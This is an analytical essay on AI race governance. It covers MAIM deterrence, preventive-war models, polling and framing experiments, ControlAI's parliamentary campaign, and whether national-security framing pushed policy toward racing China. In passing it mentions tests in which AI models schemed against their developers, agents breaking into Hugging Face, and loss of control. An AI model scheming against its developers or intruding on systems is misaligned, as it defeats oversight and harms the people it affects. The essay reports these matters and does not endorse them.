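States that do not trust each other might still hold back from racing out of fear of attack. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks (who runs the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a form of deterrence based on this fear. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to gain an insurmountable lead in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres.

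Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted to make these threats more predictable. States would tell each other in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happened inside them. Two other policies would accompany deterrence. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness would mean using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. Under this combination, as in Mark Beall's two races, a country would advance quickly in AI but stop short of superintelligence.

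Unlike the agreement Katzke and Futerman want, MAIM could work between governments that are not very worried about losing control. In the earlier two-state game with W = R = 10 and L = 20, lowering p to 0.2 creates a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races alone can then expect to gain 8 − 4 = 4, and its rival to lose 8 + 4 = 12. If an attack had a 50% chance of wrecking the project, it would save the rival 6 on average. The threat to attack is then believable if the rival expects to lose less than 6 from retaliation. The racer's expected gain falls to 2, so a project that cost more than that would not be worth starting.

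Critics doubt that states could meet these conditions. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts the paper's description of the strategic problem, but objects that states have no clear line in AI development to watch for and might not be able to stop a rival's progress by sabotage. It also expects deterrence to be volatile because the stakes and uncertainty are so great. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang admit. If clear evidence of a sharp acceleration comes late, as the AI Security Institute told Andy Burnham it might, a state might attack too late if it waits for that evidence, or attack a harmless project if it doesn't.

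To deter a nuclear attack, a country needs only to be able to survive it and strike back, but under MAIM it must spot the danger early and destroy something its rival may have copied elsewhere. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that MAIM would succeed. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of the hype about how military AI might transform deterrence.

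*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), so it is better to make the threats orderly. That is a good argument for hotlines and remote data centres, but it does not show that sabotage would work. A frightened government whose cyberattacks had failed would have to choose between giving up and attacking with missiles.

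### Would a state risk nuclear war to stay independent?

Some states have started preventive wars because they feared that a rival would become too strong to resist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might fail, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either of them going to war over what looks like harmless research.

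But they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be more likely to take such a risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already a source of conflict.

Much depends on whether superintelligence could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding an enemy's submarines or shooting down every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even if superintelligence aided them. If Fearon is right, a country with a good nuclear arsenal could keep its independence without attacking anyone. But in a crisis, a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent could still fire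 first.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that a state facing a threat to its survival could accept a risk of nuclear war to protect its sovereignty. In their model, state A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and state B does not know whether A would use it to end B's independence. B can start a war now and suffer a loss, c, or wait and risk a larger loss, V. If A has sent no signal of its intentions, B should attack when the chance that A would end its independence is greater than c/V. A government that considered subjugation only slightly worse than war would attack only if it was almost sure that A would subjugate it. If it considered subjugation ten times as bad as war, it would attack if it put the chance above 10%.

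Persuading a government to value sovereignty more highly in effect raises V, which makes preventive war more attractive. Judging outcomes by the number of deaths makes it less attractive, because a nuclear war would kill a great many people, while foreign rule might kill few.

Some strategists would rather prepare for the dangers of an AI race than try to win or slow it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's military AI. These measures could reduce the fear that leads to preventive war, but a rival might see them as preparation for such a war.

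### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

The United States could also promise not to destroy its rivals as independent states, even if AI made that easy. Patell and Guest call this restraint. It differs from restraint in the two-state game because the United States would still build the AI. They think it deserves consideration alongside other ways of preventing war, but do not claim it is the best one.

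Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to matter today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that intentions change. Voters may elect a different president, or the same president may become more ambitious once world domination looks possible.

Spending money to show good faith would not help much, because an aggressive United States would pay whatever a peaceful one would. It would want to avoid a preventive war at least as much, since it would have conquests to look forward to. A penalty for breaking the promise can work in the model, but only if it is at least as large as everything an aggressive state would gain from dominance, and damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that large.

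Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many smaller measures. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its AI systems follow, promote officials with a record of caution about using force, and give Congress more oversight of covert action and secret weapons programmes. They also suggest that the Pentagon's new steering committee on future AI reaffirm a commitment to sovereignty. They admit that some of these steps could backfire. For example, a rule about AI-designed weapons might convince China that such weapons were coming.

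A more speculative way for the United States to reassure its rivals would be to keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Tom Davidson proposes giving similar leverage to allies. The United States might try to recapture the chips, but it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

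Partly reassuring a rival may be enough to prevent war. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be first to get that advantage if it is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against China. The chance of subjugation is then 12.5%. If China would go to war at anything above 10%, American promises that lowered the chance of hostile use to 35% would reduce the chance of subjugation to just under 9% and prevent the war. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty more realistic than a case in which China is sure of both American dominance and American aggression.

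The strongest guarantee would be an AI system that refused to help conquer another country, such as the one Davidson proposes that allies demand. Developers do not yet know how to build one. Rivals would also have to confirm that the United States was not hiding another advanced system, and that this one would not help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that limits nobody could remove might also stop people from correcting a misaligned system.

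## How officials and the public respond to the argument

In the two-state game, a government's choice depended on how much it feared defeat by a rival and how much it feared losing control of the AI. The sovereignty argument is meant to increase the second fear. No published experiment seems to test whether it does so better than the argument about mass death. Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning people to read about an AI takeover that kills most of humanity, a takeover that leaves everyone alive but ruled by AI systems, or a rival country winning the AI race, and then asking them all for their views on regulation, a treaty and faster development.

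For now, the closest evidence on how people respond to the sovereignty argument comes from polls, experiments with other messages, and advocates' accounts of their own meetings. The polls and experiments involved ordinary citizens, who may react differently from ministers.

### Experiments with messages about AI

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. For each question, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

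This is only limited evidence against the deaths argument, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill a great many people, did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to relate to dangers far from their own experience, but say they have no direct evidence of either effect for AI. If remoteness is the main problem, the sovereignty argument may do no better, since a state's loss of authority over its territory is about as far from daily life as extinction. Sovereignty was not one of the six themes, and a ranking of messages cannot show whether any of them changed people's views on policy.

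*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. These results don't show which policies worried people would support.

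An older experiment did ask about policy. For GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, researchers told all respondents that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave some of them one of three short articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
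- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

The second article reduced agreement with spending more on military AI by 27%. The other two had little effect, although the third gave the same warning as the second. Three articles and two policy questions gave the study six chances to find an effect, so the single clear result may be partly due to chance. The article in favour of racing may have had little effect because all the participants had just read about the race.

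Focus groups give more recent but weaker evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

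Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. But if it explains most of the difference, the obstacle was disbelief, which neither the deaths argument nor the sovereignty argument addresses.

### Climate change as a security issue

Researchers have studied security messages much more thoroughly for climate change than for AI risk. In an experiment for *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026) asked 12,325 people in six European countries to rate three proposals: more renewable energy, better energy efficiency and a minimum energy tax. Before rating them, half read about energy shortages after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and half read about floods and droughts.

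Average support was 4.79 out of 7 after the energy-security introduction and 4.76 after the climate one. The margin of error on the difference was about 0.05 points, so the security wording could plausibly have added at most about 0.08 points.

The average combined opposite effects in different groups. Compared with the security introduction, the climate introduction raised support among people who considered climate change the most important crisis and lowered it among those more worried about the economy or immigration. A message's overall effect is the average of its effects on each group, weighted by the group's share of the population. If, hypothetically, the sovereignty argument raised support for an AI treaty by 0.3 points among the 40% of people who care most about national independence and lowered it by 0.2 points among everyone else, the overall effect would be 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 ×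 0.2 = 0. An advocate might still use the argument if the 40% included the legislators blocking the treaty.

American experiments also give mixed results. In *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, Singh and Swanson (2017) found that messages about national security, human rights and the environment had no overall effect, though some made Republicans consider climate policy less important. *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* compares three kinds of security message. The message about energy dependence had the strongest effect, but it made Republicans more favourable and Democrats less so.

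Who delivers the argument may matter more than what it says. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) showed 1,850 people a warning about climate change as a threat to either the environment or national security, and varied who it came from. According to the Center for Climate & Security (2019), the security message was significantly more persuasive when it came from military leaders, while climate scientists made people less likely to see a threat. *A Call to Arms for Climate Change* (2020) similarly reports that conservatives expressed more concern when a security message came from members of the armed forces. If AI is similar, a former defence secretary such as Des Browne is better placed to make the sovereignty argument than an AI researcher.

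There are two good reasons to doubt that AI is like climate change. American parties have disagreed about climate change for decades, whereas their voters still hold similar views on AI safety. People without a settled opinion may also be easier to persuade, though opponents may then find it easier to change their minds back.

The second reason is more serious. In the European experiment, it did not matter much which argument a person remembered, because both introductions supported the same policies: a wind farm reduces both carbon emissions and dependence on Russian gas. It matters much more with AI, because a listener who remembers only that AI is a security threat could end up supporting a race to build it when the speaker wanted restraint.

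### Polls on losing control and losing to China

Few pollsters have asked about loss of control without mentioning deaths or a rival. One exception is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters. In it, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. That question combines two claims, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. When offered a choice between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, 65% chose required review.

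The same poll allows a rough comparison of safety and security wording.

| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% |
| National-security testing by the government | 56% | 65% |

The two security proposals appealed more to Republicans than to Democrats, much as in the climate research. But even Republicans preferred safety testing to national-security testing. Among all voters, 71% supported safety testing and 59% supported national-security testing. This is only weak evidence against security wording, because the proposals differed in more than their wording and the sample included only about 339 Republicans.

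CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, tested fear of losing control against fear of a rival by asking Americans about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. It first showed them arguments on both sides. One objection was that restraint could give enemies an advantage. The arguments in favour, including the risk of such weapons getting out of control, did better. After seeing the arguments, 74% supported the treaty, down from 81% in 2024, with almost no difference between the parties. Because these weapons are made to kill people, the result does not show whether respondents were worried about loss of control or about death.

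Poll results on rivalry vary a great deal with the wording. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults, and 43% called American leadership extremely or very important. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Americans changed their minds, because a 6 on RAND's scale is barely above the midpoint.

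When pollsters make people choose between caution and speed, more people usually choose caution. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. An older poll by America's New Majority Project suggests that talk of China might change some people's views. After respondents considered the threat of a Chinese lead, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. The pollsters asked the same people the same question twice, so some may have guessed which answer the pollsters expected the second time.

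People also seem less attached to national control of AI policy than many officials are. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries evaluated possible AI rules with randomly varied features. On average, they favoured safety over innovation and international over national regulation, and their preference for international rules was strongest for military AI. American officials have treated global governance as a threat to sovereignty, but most respondents apparently did not object to it.

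### ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers

The best-documented attempt to persuade legislators is ControlAI's campaign in Britain. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by mid-May 2025 about one in three of the parliamentarians her team had met had signed the campaign's statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings and the campaign had over 100 supporters. By 5 May it had 125, including 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

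ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security", and asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. People who sign it therefore endorse the security claim themselves, but on extinction they only report what others have said. The statement also asks for less than the ban ControlAI wants, and a Labour MP could sign it just to press the government to do what it promised.

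Because the statement includes both arguments, the signatures alone can't establish which one persuaded people to sign. In one report, ControlAI called its supporters lawmakers "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat", but on a page about its British work it says they support a campaign to prevent extinction. By July, Fortune (2026) was describing the campaign as an effort to win formal recognition of a security threat.

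Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on warned García Martínez, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." They were wrong, but the word may still have put some people off, since nobody knows how many would have signed a version without it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against leading with extinction because warnings of catastrophe have not resonated.

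In her briefings, García Martínez found it better to show lawmakers the list of people who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction than to claim on her own authority that AI could kill everyone. When discussing loss of control, she quoted official sources such as Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and described tests in which AI models had schemed against their developers. She looked for simple phrases that politicians could repeat to constituents. She learned to suggest a next step early in the meeting after one parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do. A lawmaker's party made little difference to how the meetings went. Background mattered more, such as experience of computer science or of environmental problems that require cooperation.

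Some of the success had little to do with the argument. Once 40 to 50 parliamentarians had signed, supporters introduced their colleagues and recruitment became much easier. Later signers may have trusted a colleague's judgement more than the briefing.

The success rate also seems to have risen. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts it at about 48.5% for politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting. But people who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, and no comparable group of lawmakers heard a different argument. The figures also come from ControlAI.

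lgonza tries to provide a comparison by looking at eight other British campaigns, and ranks ControlAI among the fastest. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, against roughly 94 for ControlAI. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in 12 months, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 MPs after 16. It had the advantage of a popular cause and a sympathetic press, however. lgonza belongs to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and openly declares the conflict of interest. In any case, the comparison is between campaigns, so it says nothing about whether extinction or security is the better argument.

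### What people want once they agree

Advocates have fairly good reason to think that many people will accept loss of control as a serious danger without being told how many could die. They have much less reason to think that security language persuades more people than safety language, and no direct evidence about how people respond to sovereignty language. A recent incident or a trusted messenger may matter more than the choice of language.

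Persuading people that AI is dangerous also doesn't determine what they will want done about it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) found that, across nine countries, people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what it had predicted. One explanation is the security dilemma, in which people who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does. Another is that people who call AI risky may just mean that it is important. The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

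Many people also support policies that experts would see as competing. In GovAI's survey, support for more military AI was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperating with China (−0.05). The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. An advocate could cite the first comparison to claim that the public supports a ban, and an AI company could cite the second to claim that the public opposes one.

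People who fear China do not always favour racing it to build advanced AI. In focus groups run by Engagious, some of the conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. By contrast, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, members of the Biden administration grew concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT and decided that the United States had to stop China from building it first. They had come to believe that whoever did so could gain lasting dominance.

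## Whether security language has shifted policy toward racing

Critics of the security argument think it tends to backfire, because once people call AI a matter of national security, governments race to build it, whatever the speaker wanted. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early version of this warning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), years before ChatGPT, so they were not explaining events after the fact. They thought that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. But they saw similar dangers in an actual race, and acknowledged that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as China's ambition to lead the world in AI. If companies cut corners today, either the talk or the race itself could be responsible.

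The charge combines three claims that we can test separately:

- Officials come to see a rival state, instead of the AI, as the threat.
- Defence and intelligence agencies take over AI policy.
- Governments weaken safety rules or give up cooperation in order to win.

### How China became the threat

In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that some people working on AI safety in 2021 and 2022 wanted to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, and thought governments could do this by controlling the chips needed to build it. Their attention then narrowed to the risk that China would misuse AI or reach AGI first. Triolo notes that Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create a "perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but says that by 2025 Amodei had become a staunch proponent of winning that race.

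Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, finds a similar change in AI companies' public messages, which went from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about an adversary. Werner treats this as securitisation, with an AI-advanced China as the threat and the American government as the audience. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, report Vice President J.D. Vance's worry that, if America paused to work on safety, its people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." His warning appeals to self-government, but it presents China as the threat.

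The weakness in this account is that concern about Chinese competition came first. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader by 2030. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Few politicians were then worried about AI escaping human control, so for most of Washington, China could not have replaced AI as the perceived threat.

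The change Triolo describes did happen among a smaller group who started with worries about AI itself, and some of them became influential. One was Jason Matheny, who researched existential risk at Oxford and later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work on export controls for advanced chips to people including Matheny.

China's progress could also explain the new focus, even without lobbying. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which security officials would have noticed. It is less clear that China is trying to build superintelligence. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, and no concerted government effort to pool the country's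 computing power, which a state AGI project would need. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to join such a race. American officials therefore have good reason to worry about Chinese cyberattacks and military AI, but much less reason to rush towards superintelligence for fear that China is about to build it.

Politicians' speeches may also exaggerate how far the focus has moved. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* maps how terms are linked in AI governance texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, the five best-connected terms were "risk", "AI", "right", "privacy" and "automated system", none of which names a rival state. In the Chinese texts, the top term was *anquan*, which means both safety and security, so the distinction between the two that worries Western critics is harder to express in Chinese.

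### Who runs AI policy

The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Palantir and Scale AI, which had urged the Pentagon to spend more because of China, won large contracts in the same period. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Donald Trump later chose the director of national intelligence to chair his AI task force.

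Defence officials may accept risks that others would not, so it matters who decides. Arbel and Tokson report that when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into various systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He recognised that AI might not do what people intend, but decided that falling behind was worse.

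Some of this has an innocent explanation. Armies buy useful technology whatever anyone calls it, and cybersecurity agencies should handle a model that can break into computer systems. The AI order that Trump shelved in May 2026 would have given the Office of the National Cyber Director new tasks, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. That seems sensible for an order about cyberattacks.

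Civilian agencies have also kept a role. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, is in the Commerce Department. But by Yusuf Mahmood's figures, the Pentagon requested 60 times as much for AI in 2024 alone as the center had received since 2023.

Defenders of security language say it brings money and staff to AI testing. Britain is their best example, since ministers kept funding the AI Safety Institute after renaming it the AI Security Institute. However, the institute was already testing models under its old name, and much of the new money in the latest budget is for defence against attackers. Nobody has shown that the new name protected the institute's budget, although it may have.

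### Rules that governments delayed, weakened or never passed

On 21 May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order asking AI companies to share new models with the government before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the order to fears that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger national security and the economy. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) adds that the push for vetting followed growing concern in the banking industry and other institutions. According to Lawfare, the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Trump said the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

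Security arguments were behind both the executive order and its postponement, since the models' capabilities had frightened officials and Trump was worried about China. His stated reason may not have been his only one, though. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning with concerns from the industry and, according to one official, "derailed it". Another official suggested in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that egos might be to blame, because "Everyone hates each other in the political tech space."

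Trump signed an order on 2 June, though Fortune (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear how much it differed from the version he had rejected. Concern about China therefore seems to have delayed the order by 12 days, and may also have shortened the time for review, which was longer in an earlier draft.

Companies had been making the same argument for longer. In March 2025 they told the White House what they wanted from its AI Action Plan, and Abiri collects the results:

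- OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said state AI laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the government.
- Google wanted a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly to protect national security.
- Amazon said open markets and policies that encourage technological dynamism would best serve national security.
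- Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but also wanted agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained in AI development helps national security more than removing any risk through oversight would. He argues that this belief is mistaken even if national security is the only goal, because leads in AI do not last, good rules often help innovation, and unregulated AI gives adversaries new ways to attack. He therefore argues for stronger regulation on national security grounds.

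The submissions are good evidence of what companies wanted and which argument they expected to work, but not of why the government acted. Trump had already ordered officials to dismantle Biden's AI measures in January, about two months before the companies wrote.

Lobbyists have also used the argument against particular bills. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Meta spent more than $85 million on a campaign group that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. The investor Marc Andreessen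 has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he mentions China. This is the most direct testimony that the argument changes minds, although Andreessen is describing his own success in persuading people.

Security language does not always shift policy toward racing. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. Transformer reports that one official concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

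Some of the critics' sources are less independent than they look. Transformer based its article largely on a study co-written by its own editor, Shakeel Hashim, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had co-written the 2018 warning. Hashim also appears in Responsible Statecraft as an expert on why lobbyists talk about China. Transformer discloses that its main funder has financed think tanks that helped shape Biden's China strategy. These links don't make the reporting wrong, but they make it closer to the work of one research programme than to several independent confirmations.

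### Safety limits during an earlier race

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use the supposed race with China to push AI into military systems without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. They compare this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later developed methods for deciding how safe nuclear power should be. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in ordinary life. He thought engineers should estimate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept.

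Starr worked during a nuclear arms race, so rivalry does not automatically destroy safety standards. If standards for AI are weak, rivalry with China cannot be the only cause. Khlaaf and Myers West also blame vague definitions and technologists who make decisions that belong to the public.

Starr's limits applied to power stations, however, and weapons programmes took much greater risks. According to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), dangerous microbes escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and early-warning systems on both sides falsely reported nuclear attacks. Similarly, a government could regulate hospital chatbots strictly and still take reckless risks with the AI it considers decisive.

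### Has rivalry ended cooperation?

Triolo thinks American policy on China has blocked progress towards international safety rules. Some direct evidence of harm comes from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Several British experts have also warned that talk of an arms race could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

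But the two governments have continued to negotiate with each other. China signed the Bletchley Declaration about a year after the United States first imposed sweeping controls on chip exports. A year after that, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 American newspapers reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI. These are modest steps, and we cannot know what the two countries would have agreed to without the rivalry.

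### Companies have their own reasons to race

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the race to AGI that actually exists is mainly between American companies. When Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety at OpenAI, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was complaining about commercial pressure, and Daniel Kokotajlo said much the same about OpenAI and Anthropic in Senate testimony in September 2026.

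Companies also have other arguments against regulation. In 2023 Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its rules were too strict. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) describes how, at Senate hearings that began that year, he linked light regulation to American values and the interests of small businesses, while a witness from IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses. If China had no AI industry, these companies would probably still have raced each other and resisted rules. Fear of China gives them a better argument and politicians a patriotic reason to agree.

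That reason would be weaker if politicians doubted that the race could be won. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race has no finish line, because knowledge about AI spreads so fast that a leader helps its rivals catch up. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it kept its methods secret. But competitors now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. On this view, a country could win for good only by conquering its rival or permanently disabling the rival's AI industry, which very few supporters of the race say they want.

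An AI able to improve itself might let the leading country pull away. Arbel and Tokson reply that the improvements would have to compound exponentially, and that electricity and factories would soon become the limit. China is strong in both. By August 2026 AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so we may find out fairly soon whether they are right. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead has some value, and want officials to weigh it against the drawbacks, as they do for medicines or cars.

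### Chip exports, a hard case

Export controls on AI chips could be a way to weaken a rival or a safety measure, since slowing the country in second place gives the leader more time to be careful. Biden's October 2022 controls had both origins. People worried about AI itself had suggested controlling computing power, and officials interested in economic pressure had been looking for chokepoints, which are goods that a rival needs and cannot easily make.

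A government that restricted chips mainly for safety would probably also limit the most dangerous work at home, use some of the time it gained to proceed more carefully, and offer to relax the controls in return for limits it could verify. Gladstone AI's plan for the State Department combined export controls with licences for American developers. Biden adopted export controls but only voluntary testing, and told agencies to speed up their own use of AI, which suggests that rivalry was the main motive and safety a secondary one.

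Trump's policy fits neither motive well. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how his administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again within months, which annoyed security experts. The administration later authorised exports of the H200, which Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) interprets as a signal of power. Sacks had argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China would have less reason to develop its own. Nvidia, which profits from the sales, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic says America must keep the chips to itself. People use the race to justify both selling chips and withholding them, so talk of a race cannot by itself explain which policy a government chooses.

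The controls are meant to slow China, but they can also provoke it. China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, and in 2024 it set up a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange of measures a "snowball effect". Triolo fears that, in the worst case, Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan and its chip factories if they believed American companies were close to AGI.

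Chips are one of the few parts of AI development that inspectors can count, so officials who learn to track them to compete with rival countries could also use those skills to verify an arms control treaty. China would be more likely to agree to one if export controls had not already convinced it that chip tracking was meant to keep it weak.

### When the threat is the AI itself

Most of this evidence is about rivalry with China. The sovereignty argument is the narrower claim that an uncontrolled AI would take power from every state, including the one that built it. The company submissions and advertisements described here did not include that claim, and their sponsors probably would not have wanted to include it, because it is also a reason to restrain American companies. Their success or failure is therefore very weak evidence of how the sovereignty argument would affect policy.

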